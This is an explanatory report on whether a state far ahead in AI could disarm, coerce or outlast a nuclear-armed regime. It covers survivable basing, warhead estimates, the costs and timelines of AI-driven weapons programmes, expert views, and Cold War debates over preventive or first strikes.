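# Could a state far ahead in AI coerce or disarm a nuclear-armed regime?

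## What protects a nuclear-armed regime, and what would it take to remove that protection?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and many strategists think these weapons protect a government from foreign powers, however rich or advanced those powers become. Russia is the usual example. The American economy is roughly fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger. Yet Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that there are firm limits on what the United States can make Russia do. If Russia cares enough about an issue, it can respond to pressure by raising the risk of nuclear war.

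A very large lead in artificial intelligence (AI) might change that, mainly by making military research and production much faster and cheaper. In this report, "the leading state" is the state far ahead in AI, and "the lagging state" is the nuclear-armed state far behind it. A lead is decisive if it is large enough, and lasts long enough, for the leading state to overcome the lagging state's defences before the lagging state can adapt. Specialists disagree about whether any lead could be decisive against nuclear weapons. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, examines whether human-level AI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mostly spread destructive capabilities to more actors.

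### Deterrence and the second strike

A state can deter an attacker by convincing it that an attack would take too many resources or might well fail, or by threatening a penalty that outweighs whatever the attacker would gain, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained in the same interview. Nuclear weapons deter mostly through the threatened penalty. In a 1946 passage quoted by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, concluded that the military had so far existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

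The threat of retaliation works only if the weapons needed to carry it out survive the attack. If a state kept all 200 of its warheads at two airfields, a rival able to hit both without warning would have little to fear, and in a crisis it might feel pressed to try. Moving 20 of those warheads to a submarine that nobody can find would make the same attack close to suicidal. Strategists therefore care less about the size of an arsenal than about second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force.

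A counterforce attack targets a rival's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, rather than its cities. It can aim to disarm the rival or to limit damage. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to leave the rival unable to retaliate. In damage limitation, the attacker expects some retaliation and tries to reduce the harm. The line between the two depends on how much damage a leader would accept, which is disputed. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expects that a state with only a few missiles left would fire them at population centres and industry, so even a small remnant could destroy one or two of the attacker's cities.

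A state can also use threats to make another state act or give something up, which the economist Thomas Schelling called compellence. Deterrence only requires the target to hold back, but compellence requires it to do something publicly, such as withdrawing an army or handing over its warheads, which humiliates its leaders. Winter-Levy argued that when two states can each destroy the other, the outcome depends less on which is more powerful than on which cares more about the issue and will take the greater risk. A regime would care a great deal about a demand that threatened its survival.

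### How states keep their weapons usable

Nuclear forces survive an attack by being hard to destroy, being hard to find, or leaving before it lands. Each of the four common basing methods relies on a different mix of these protections.

A silo is a hardened underground tube that holds one missile. Its location is known, so it relies on its concrete and a fast launch for protection. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, and that silo missiles have the fastest reaction time and the communications that are hardest to disrupt. A state that fears losing its silos can adopt launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation when sensors indicate an attack, before the attacker's warheads land.

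A mobile launcher is a truck or rail vehicle that carries and fires a missile. It has little armour, so it survives by hiding and moving. In peacetime, though, Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations and send them out only when tension rises. Submarines are harder to find, and analysts generally regard them as the most survivable way to base nuclear weapons. They are expensive to keep at sea, so most navies have only a fraction of them on patrol on a normal day, with the rest in port. Bombers can take off at short notice and, unlike missiles, can turn back, but they are vulnerable on the ground, where Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers in 2025.

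These weapons are useless without an order. Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, people, communications and procedures that a state uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. Lalwani counted more than 150 separate systems in the United States, while the Modern War Institute counts more than 250, probably because they differ on what to include. Infrared satellites detect the flare of a launch, ground radars confirm it, command posts connect leaders with their advisers, and several communication links carry the decision to crews.

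A state under nuclear attack has to detect the incoming missiles, confirm the attack, decide how to respond and transmit the order before the missiles land. Most land-based missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China would arrive in under 30 minutes. According to the US Defense Department, China's new early-warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. That would leave Chinese leaders perhaps 25 minutes for the remaining steps, or less if the missiles came from a submarine close to the coast.

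### Nine different targets

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the most complete public estimates. The figures below are its estimates for January 2026 and exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantling. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the others are in storage.

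| State | Warheads | Deployed | Main basing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 intercontinental missiles in silos and on mobile launchers; 13 submarines; about 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 silo missiles; 14 submarines; 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | about 34 | About 340 silos, not all loaded; about 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and 300 for shorter-range ones, a third of these with a nuclear role; 6 submarines; 20 bombers |
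| France | 290 | 280 | 4 submarines; about 50 aircraft |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4 submarines, one of them at sea |
| India | 190 | about 12 | 88 launchers on land; 48 aircraft; 3 submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 launchers on land; 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 50 missiles on land; about 50 aircraft; possibly 20 cruise missiles on submarines |
| North Korea | about 60 | 0 | Missiles on land, number of launchers uncertain; no operational submarine missile |

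The attacker's task would differ greatly from country to country. Against Russia, it would have to deal with silos, trucks, submarines and bombers all at once, and nearly 1,800 warheads are already with operational forces. Britain has almost four times as many warheads as North Korea, but on an ordinary day its guaranteed retaliation depends on one submarine carrying about 40 of them. To disarm Britain, an attacker would mainly have to find and destroy that submarine while striking the port at the same moment, and finding it would be the hardest part.

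China has long stored nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles, so a surprise attack in peacetime would catch few weapons ready to fire. But it is now filling new silo fields, and its submarines patrol almost continuously. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pentagon projection of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues treat the Pentagon's figures with some caution because they can reproduce even its current count of over 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to silos that China is still bringing into service.

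Missile range matters as well as numbers. None of Pakistan's operational missiles flies much beyond 2,000 kilometres, which is enough to cover India but not to reach North America. North Korea has tested intercontinental missiles, but Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that it has an operational warhead for one. Second-strike capability therefore depends on the adversary. Pakistan can have it against India but not against the United States, because it could threaten only American forces and partners within range.

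All these numbers are estimates. Kristensen and colleagues are most confident in their figures for the United States, Russia, Britain and France, less confident in their figure for China, and least confident in those for Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. Even the American and Russian figures have had no official check since the New START treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. North Korea is estimated to have assembled 60 warheads but may have enough material for 90 or more. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than outside analysts, but a planner who does not know whether a country has 60 warheads or 90 cannot be sure of destroying them all.

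### What an attacker would have to do

Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy the arsenal before it can fire, cut it off from the people who give the orders, or intercept what it launches. Defeating a second strike is conceivable only if the attacker combines them. In an invented example, a lagging state has 300 warheads and a strike destroys 90 per cent of them, leaving 30. If the launch order reaches only half of the surviving crews, they launch 15 warheads. If interceptors stop two in three of those, 5 get through. The example is too favourable to the attacker, because warheads survive in groups. Winter-Levy put the load of a single missile submarine at as many as 200.

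Pimpale breaks the task into six requirements. The attacker must:

- prevent launch on warning, by arriving fast or by disabling the warning system
- find and destroy the submarines
- find and destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy every silo
- stop the missiles that survive
- overcome the nuclear taboo, the strong reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all

The attacker has to meet all of these requirements at the same time, with no rehearsal. The last requirement is political, but Pimpale also ties it to technology, because more accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill fewer civilians. He argues that meeting the requirements at scale is physically possible but too expensive, and that this expense has protected nuclear states. If he is right, anything that makes weapons and sensors drastically cheaper for one side threatens that protection.

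### Disarming, coercing and outlasting

Talk of "overcoming" a nuclear deterrent runs together three outcomes that need different means.

Disarming a regime means taking away its ability to retaliate. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that a state whose AI could disable every rival arsenal could dictate terms to the rest of the world, demand tribute or annex territory, all without setting off a weapon. Pimpale sketches a version in which the leading state builds its superiority in the open, and the lagging state's leaders give in because they see that they could not survive a war. This looks like coercion, but it depends on disarmament, because it works only if the lagging state has already lost its ability to retaliate.

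*Coercing* a regime that keeps its weapons means winning concessions from a government that can still destroy cities. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president facing the real prospect of nuclear war believed the United States could safely dominate each step of escalation. Yet an intact arsenal still leaves much unprotected. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear threats carry little credibility in wars fought through third parties. They conclude that a nuclear state that lost the AI race would lose much of its influence abroad but keep the ability to defend its own territory.

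*Outlasting* a regime means leaving its weapons alone and waiting for it to fall or change from within, perhaps with some help from sanctions or propaganda. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 with its nuclear arsenal intact. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a study of how institutions might become permanent, lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social change that favours new values as past sources of instability. A second-strike capability guards against foreign intervention but not against a leader's ageing and death.

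Proof that AI cannot find submarines would be strong evidence that a state far ahead in AI could not disarm a nuclear-armed regime, weaker evidence that it could not coerce one, and almost no evidence that it could not outlast one.

### The parity thesis

The claim that a nuclear-armed regime is safe only while it roughly keeps up in AI can be set out as an argument:

1. A regime's immunity from outside powers rests on its ability to retaliate.
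2. That ability depends on technology that the rival cannot defeat.
3. A large enough lead in AI could defeat it.
4. So the regime's immunity holds only under rough technological parity.

Pimpale comes close to asserting all four premises. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the more guarded claim that a technological edge becomes a decisive advantage only if it can overcome even the strongest nuclear deterrent a rival could build. Winter-Levy and Lalwani largely accept this condition but doubt that AI will meet it. The disagreement is mostly over premise 3. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a lead that starts small might widen quickly once AI automates AI research.

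Premise 1 can be tested against history. If states have held back from attacking a rival that could not retaliate, something besides retaliation was protecting that rival. The premise can also be tested in the present, since threats, sanctions or subversion might work against a regime whose arsenal is intact. Premise 2 depends on how far retaliation relies on equipment and how far it relies on people and procedures that would carry on after a cyberattack or the leader's death.

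Premise 3 needs the most engineering. It requires a believable path from better AI to better weapons. Those weapons would then have to defeat missiles on land and at sea, and whatever gets launched, completely enough that a leader would dare to rely on them.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a lagging state must nearly match its rival in AI to keep its deterrent. But decoys, tunnels, extra warheads and standing orders to retaliate are all old technology. If they are enough to preserve the deterrent, the conclusion could be false even if premise 3 is true of today's arsenals.

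## How could a lead in AI become military power over a nuclear-armed state?

A lead in AI gives a state military power over a nuclear-armed rival only if the state can use it to find, disable or stop the rival's weapons. It can use AI software to get more out of the data and weapons it already has. It can also use AI to make research, design and production so cheap that it can afford hardware no state has yet managed to buy in sufficient numbers. The software approach is faster and easier to hide. The hardware approach could achieve more, but it takes years and a rival would probably notice.

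### Software for existing sensors and weapons

American satellites, aircraft and listening posts probably already collect more data than human analysts can process. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, first published in Foreign Affairs, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) describe how AI could combine this data with reports from drones, ground sensors and informants to follow mobile launchers. If analysts had time to examine only a tenth of the images of a region where launchers hide, software that examined all of them could reveal the launchers' habits and hiding places from pictures already in the archive.

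AI-assisted hacking also belongs to this path. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asks what the government would do if a laboratory's next model could match a million top programmers. Mitre, who works at the research organisation RAND but was giving his own views, warns that such a model might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", a capability that decides a conflict for whoever has it first. His example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace. The victim could still have working nuclear weapons, so such a strike would not amount to disarmament.

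In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals might not know about a breakthrough in processing intelligence, because the satellites would look the same before and after. They would then have no reason to change how they hide their weapons. But software cannot recover what no sensor recorded. A secret advantage is also more useful for a surprise attack than for blackmail, because to coerce a rival, the leading state would have to show that it can find the launchers, and the rival would then start hiding them differently.

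### Hardware that a state could suddenly afford

On the hardware path, AI does the work of engineers. Pimpale expects AI agents to write software, design circuits and mechanical parts, and handle the documentation and coordination that slow large projects. People would still run the experiments and factories, and his forecast does not depend on better robots. The leading state would use the savings to build surveillance satellites, underwater drones, more accurate missiles and perhaps 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

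Rivals would notice construction on that scale but might misjudge its purpose. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons, which the Outer Space Treaty bans, as a data centre in space, or secretly enable a communications network such as Starlink to watch the ground by radar. Both schemes would fail if a spy exposed them. Interceptors that hit missiles just after launch would be much harder to disguise.

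Whether cheaper hardware would help depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In an example from Pimpale, the lagging state can build another missile for $1 million, and the leading state needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, so the ratio is 10 to 1 against the leading state. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the lagging state would spend ten times as much on each new missile as the leading state would spend to stop it.

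The example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a missile can carry several warheads and decoys. If interceptors cost $100,000 each, the leading state loses its cost advantage once it needs more than ten per missile.

The importance of the ratio also depends on each side's wealth. The American economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, so the United States could spend ten dollars for every North Korean dollar more or less indefinitely. It could just about do so against Russia if both countries devoted the same share of their income to the contest, but it could not do so against China. Cost therefore protects China far better than it protects North Korea, and China also has the strongest AI of any American rival.

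### How much cheaper could weapons become?

In the example, the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. This would be a large improvement for the leading state, and enough if that state were much richer than its opponent, but it would not make the interceptor cheaper than the missile.

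Even a tenfold fall needs some defending. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to estimate how much of the cost of aerospace is mental work that AI could take over:

| Type of spending | Share of total | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis, plus test facilities, propellant and hardware |
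| Administration and sales | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials and bought-in parts |

If AI did everything in the first two rows at no cost and the costs in the third stayed the same, total costs would fall to between 31 and 51 per cent of their present level, a twofold to threefold saving. A tenfold saving would also require the costs in the third row to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

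Pimpale argues that the prices of bought-in parts could fall a long way, because they include the cost of other companies' mental work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the price covers research and the tests that qualify the part for space, spread over few units. He expects larger savings still in weapons manufacture, where companies pay for more paperwork and for staff with security clearances.

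The two companies may not be a good guide to a military programme. Both have been developing new rockets, which raises research's share of their spending. A state making tens of thousands of identical interceptors would spread the design cost over so many units that materials and factory work would make up most of the price. Mass production would make each unit cheaper, but a rich state could get that saving without AI. Pimpale also cites a 2021 index that puts aerospace in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. The index measures how far AI's abilities overlap with an industry's work, not how much money AI would save. On this evidence, a severalfold fall in costs seems plausible and a tenfold one possible if the savings reach all the way down the supply chain, but a hundredfold fall is unsupported.

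### Two to five years?

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival. He deliberately does not specify how large that lead must be, so his estimate covers how long the process would take but not when it would start.

The lower figure of two years is hard to reconcile with his own analysis. He regards missile defence as what makes the scheme viable, and he allows three to five years to build it. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, will take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. A state could be ready in two years only if it had started building the shield before its AI lead was sufficient, or was willing to attack without one.

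Better AI would shorten some stages of a weapons programme much more than others. The stages it could not speed up would limit the pace of the whole programme, a constraint engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a programme takes ten years, of which design, software and paperwork take six, and experiments, test flights and factory construction take four. An AI that did the first group instantly would cut the programme to four years. Even a much better AI would not shorten it further unless it also found a way to run fewer experiments.

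Pimpale accepts this limit and names manufacturing as one of the largest uncertainties. Building hundreds of thousands of interceptors to a consistent standard takes knowledge that factory workers have mostly never written down, so there is little for an AI to learn from. The interceptors meant for orbit would then have to wait for rockets.

The leading state could test only parts of its attack in advance. It can fire interceptors at its own target missiles, but it cannot test malware on the rival's command network or practise sinking the rival's submarines, because that might look like the start of the attack. It would have to rely on models of the target, whose accuracy depends on its intelligence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that the armed forces would have to absorb the new systems into large bureaucracies and prepare thousands of steps with little room for error. Mitre similarly concludes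 from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. For any plan that includes a missile shield, five years looks more realistic than two.

### The race between conversion and adaptation

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy described the central question as how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how fast the threatened state adapts. A capability that takes five years to build can still be decisive if the rival needs ten years to counter it.

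A window of vulnerability opens when the leading state's new capability is ready and closes when the lagging state's countermeasures are ready. The closing date depends on when the lagging state notices the threat and how long it needs to respond. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the timing. Year 0 is the start of the leading state's programme.

| Programme | Ready | Rival notices | Rival's response takes | Window |
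|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile shield, quick rival | Year 4 | Year ½ | 3 years | None |
| Missile shield, slow rival | Year 4 | Year 1 | 5 years | Year 4 to year 6 |
| Secret image-analysis software | Year ½ | Year 2 | 6 months | Year ½ to year 2½ |

The quick rival has its countermeasures in place by year 3½, before the shield is finished, so the shield never gives the leading state an advantage. The software gives the leading state two years of advantage, because the rival takes a year and a half to discover that it is exposed and another six months to respond. A lagging state's deterrent may therefore depend as much on its intelligence service as on its engineers.

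The leading state would also need several temporary advantages to overlap. Finding every mobile launcher would be of little use if the submarines were still hidden and the leading state's missile defenses were unfinished. During parts of the Cold War, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Soviet Union was somewhat slow to adapt. Even so, Winter-Levy said, the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike, although Pimpale notes that many Americans in the 1980s believed their country was almost able to carry one out.

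Past technologies also arrived slowly enough for rivals to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States acquiring a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. In that scenario, American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union diversified its forces. The paper argues that AI could produce advances that large by automating military research.

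Analysts disagree about whether the leading or the lagging state would win a long series of moves and countermoves. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the lagging state has the easier task, because it can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive its launchers faster without matching its rival's technology. Pimpale agrees that keeping the ability to retaliate tends to be easier than defending against retaliation, but expects the leading state to answer each countermeasure faster than the lagging state can devise the next one. His argument is stronger when the response is a design problem than when it requires more satellites or interceptors, which the leading state can build only as fast as its factories allow.

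### How large is the lead now?

In 2026, Pimpale estimated the American lead over China at about seven months. At the end of that year, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest public American ones. The true gap may be wider, because the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models.

A seven-month lead is much shorter than the three to five years construction would take. If the lead stayed the same, China would have AI as good as the AI that designed the American system long before the United States finished building it. China could then use that AI to design countermeasures. The lead would probably have to grow to several years to be decisive against China.

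Pimpale gives two reasons why a lead in AI might widen. AI that helps build better AI would compound whatever lead a country already had. Laboratories might also start treating their methods as national secrets, which would slow the leaks that now keep competitors close together. He is very uncertain which country would end up ahead, but thinks slower AI progress would favour China because of its greater industrial capacity. That capacity matters for weapons as well as for chips and power stations, so China might turn a modest lead into hardware faster than the United States could turn a larger one.

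Russia has no significant AI industry, and Pimpale expects its armed forces to depend on open models several years behind the frontier. That forecast already looks too pessimistic about open models, the best of which are Chinese and only months behind. Anyone with enough chips can run them, so Russia's disadvantage may be less in the quality of its models than in how many copies it can run and how well its industry can use them.

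Pimpale's timeline for AI also became outdated quickly. He cited a measurement by the research group METR showing that AI could complete hour-long software tasks 80 per cent of the time, and he expected systems that could handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. By December 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His scenario for 2032 to 2038 has AI doing most programming, but AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. He noted that AI had begun to make new discoveries in mathematics and physics, though most assessments found that it lacked creativity.

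Designing hardware is harder for AI than writing code. When Pimpale wrote, the leading models were still poor at interpreting images and often made mistakes in physical reasoning. He attributes this to a shortage of training data, since people rarely write down what they know about everyday physical objects, and he expects laboratories to fill the gap once doing so is profitable.

Faster progress in software brings forward the date when AI could do much of the design work on a weapons programme, perhaps by several years. It has much less effect on the time needed to test and build the weapons, and it does not widen the lead if China progresses just as fast.

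### Who expects a decisive advantage?

Several prominent figures in AI think a lead could overcome nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, have argued that advanced AI could give one state complete dominance over its rivals. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, they think superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could create opportunities for a disarming strike. They propose that states deter each other from seeking it by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be decisive even against a nuclear deterrent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive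 of Anthropic, is more tentative. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he doubts that nuclear deterrence would be reliable against much more powerful AI, which might find ways to locate submarines or attack early-warning satellites.

Pimpale belongs with this group, but he assumes less. The AI in his scenario has to do engineering work cheaply and without rest, but it need not be superintelligent, and the weapons it helps to build rely on technologies that engineers already understand. This makes his version easier to check than one that depends on inventions nobody can describe yet, but also more exposed to doubts about manufacturing and testing.

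Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker would need to be nearly certain that a disarming strike would work, and a lagging state has many cheap ways to create doubt. They make an exception for a sudden jump in capability. If AI research became fully automated, they write, the resulting systems might threaten deterrence in ways nobody can predict. So their disagreement with Pimpale is largely about how fast AI will advance, and evidence that laboratories were close to automating their own research should move them towards his view.

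Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence without making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Militaries can use AI to deceive as well as to detect, and Perry World House reports that Geist describes AI as a "fog of war machine". On this view, better AI on both sides could leave an attacker less certain of what it sees. Geist also suspects that some problems in carrying out a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, though Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. The argument from deception is most reassuring for a state with decent AI of its own, because a state with very poor AI would have to rely on older methods of deception against a rival much better equipped to detect them.

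*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal mostly gives a state time to build a better deterrent. China could use that time because it has its own AI industry, so the United States probably could not disarm it. Russia would be unable to do the same, and would eventually fall too far behind economically and militarily to protect itself. Smaller nuclear powers are even more exposed. This argument assumes that lagging states cannot get good AI from elsewhere, which is less certain as open Chinese models spread.

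RAND researchers have concentrated on how states might act if they expect AI to give one side a decisive advantage. Their *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Later versions add wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think an all-out race driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting advantage would seriously endanger the United States itself. They would prefer that it make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a wonder weapon could still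 start a war to prevent it.

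## When have states considered disarming a nuclear or near-nuclear rival, and what did they decide?

Governments have come close to preventive war because they feared a rival's future weapons. American leaders discussed attacking the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and China in the early 1960s. In 1969 a Soviet official asked how the United States would react if his country attacked China. No government is known to have tried to destroy the whole arsenal of a nuclear-armed state, but Israel and the United States have bombed the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons. Historians know most about the American debates because the United States has declassified many of the documents.

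### The American monopoly and the preventive war debate

The United States was the only nuclear power from August 1945 to August 1949. If nuclear retaliation were a state's only protection, the Soviet Union should have been in the greatest danger in those years.

The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States only limited power over the Soviet Union. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and its planners had poor maps of the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender. The planners also expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning most of Western Europe, a threat that gave the Soviet Union some deterrent before it had a bomb.

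The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, strengthened the case for attacking soon. In 1950 the United States had about 300 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps five. Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that year that he could break up the Soviet atomic bases in a week if someone gave him the order. The Air Force suspended him. NSC 68, the 1950 review that shaped early Cold War strategy, had already rejected preventive war. It argued that bombing probably would not make Soviet leaders surrender or stop their army, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

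In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower rejected the idea, and by the end of the year his formal policy ruled out preventive war. He also doubted that victory would be worth having and asked his officers what they would do with a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

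Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and it only partly explains American restraint afterwards. Fear for Western Europe, a shortage of bombs, bad intelligence and moral objections all discouraged an attack, and it is hard to tell which mattered most.

### The first-strike study of 1961

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers until December to accept a peace treaty that would have changed the status of West Berlin. President Kennedy had only one plan to use if fighting over the city led to nuclear war, SIOP-62. A full-strength attack would use about 3,400 weapons and, by official estimates, kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. It would be so large that Soviet forces would almost certainly see it coming and fire.

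In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, sketched a much smaller surprise attack. He began with 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases that bombers would use on the way to the United States, and 16 points at no more than eight missile sites. He assumed that the staging bases could wait for a second wave, which left 62 points for the first. Censors removed this assumption from Kaysen's text, but Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, points out that it survives in an officer's summary. For 21 of the 62 points, a bomber could also hit a neighbouring target within 20 minutes, so 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen allowed for the loss of a quarter of the force on the way, which raised the number to 55. The bombers would cross the border at low altitude in scattered places and reach their first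 targets within 15 minutes of each other.

Kaysen thought this raid might kill 500,000 to a million Soviet citizens and had "a fair probability" of substantial success. But he called his assumed loss rate "quite arbitrary" and acknowledged that the Americans might not have found every missile site. They could target only four of the eight sites he allowed for. He also noted that bombers might have moved to other bases or already be in the air, and that missile submarines might be at sea.

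A first strike that missed even one or two Soviet intercontinental missiles could have left millions of Americans dead. Kaysen estimated that a few megatons on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people, because a handful of large weapons could destroy New York and Chicago, and he assumed that each missile carried a seven-megaton warhead. He hoped that Khrushchev would hold back any remaining weapons if the United States spared Soviet cities and threatened to destroy them next, but admitted that this was speculation.

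Kennedy asked his generals whether a limited first strike was feasible. Burr describes a meeting on 20 September at which General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable and the United States had located the key targets. Power doubted the estimate that the Soviet Union had only about 20 missile pads. Kennedy asked how quickly Soviet crews could launch, and learned a week later that they would need up to three hours from routine standby, but only 5 to 10 minutes if they were on alert with their missiles fuelled. A raid spread over 15 minutes would have been too slow against a force on alert, and a crisis serious enough to justify the raid would probably have put the Soviet crews on alert.

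The Joint Chiefs never took up Kaysen's plan. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, and Kennedy settled for a public speech on American nuclear strength and private letters to Khrushchev, so he never had to decide whether to order the raid. Kaysen had also designed it as a less terrible alternative to SIOP-62 in a war that was already going badly in Europe, not as a way for the United States to use its superiority to remove a rival in peacetime.

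A year later, Kennedy faced a smaller version of the problem when the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he chose a blockade over an air strike. General Maxwell Taylor had told him that the Air Force could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles. American reconnaissance had found 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles on the island, so even a strike that met Taylor's figure would have left about 12.

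### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a border island in March 1969. On 18 August, a Soviet embassy official, Boris Davydov, asked an American diplomat over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier and probably had a few dozen weapons, which could reach cities in the Soviet Far East but probably not Moscow.

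The Soviet Union could have wrecked China's known test site and production plants. It was less likely to find every finished weapon, and even if it had, China's huge army could have tied it down in a long land war. It also did not get American support, as Nixon had told his advisers that a crushing Chinese defeat would not serve American interests. Because much of the Soviet record is still secret, historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were preparing to attack China or trying to frighten it.

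If the Soviets were trying to frighten China, they partly succeeded. China's prime minister met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October. But China gave up neither its weapons nor its territorial claims. A state with overwhelming nuclear superiority had got a weakly armed one to negotiate, a much smaller concession than disarmament.

### China before its first bomb

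China had been more vulnerable before its first test. In the early 1960s Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing its nuclear facilities or sending in saboteurs, and his aides discussed military action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001). *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the fullest account. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

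American intelligence on China's nuclear programme was poor. In August 1964 analysts thought China was short of plutonium and would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October, using uranium from a plant analysts had not expected to be producing yet. An attack on the suspected source of plutonium might have missed the programme's most important facility.

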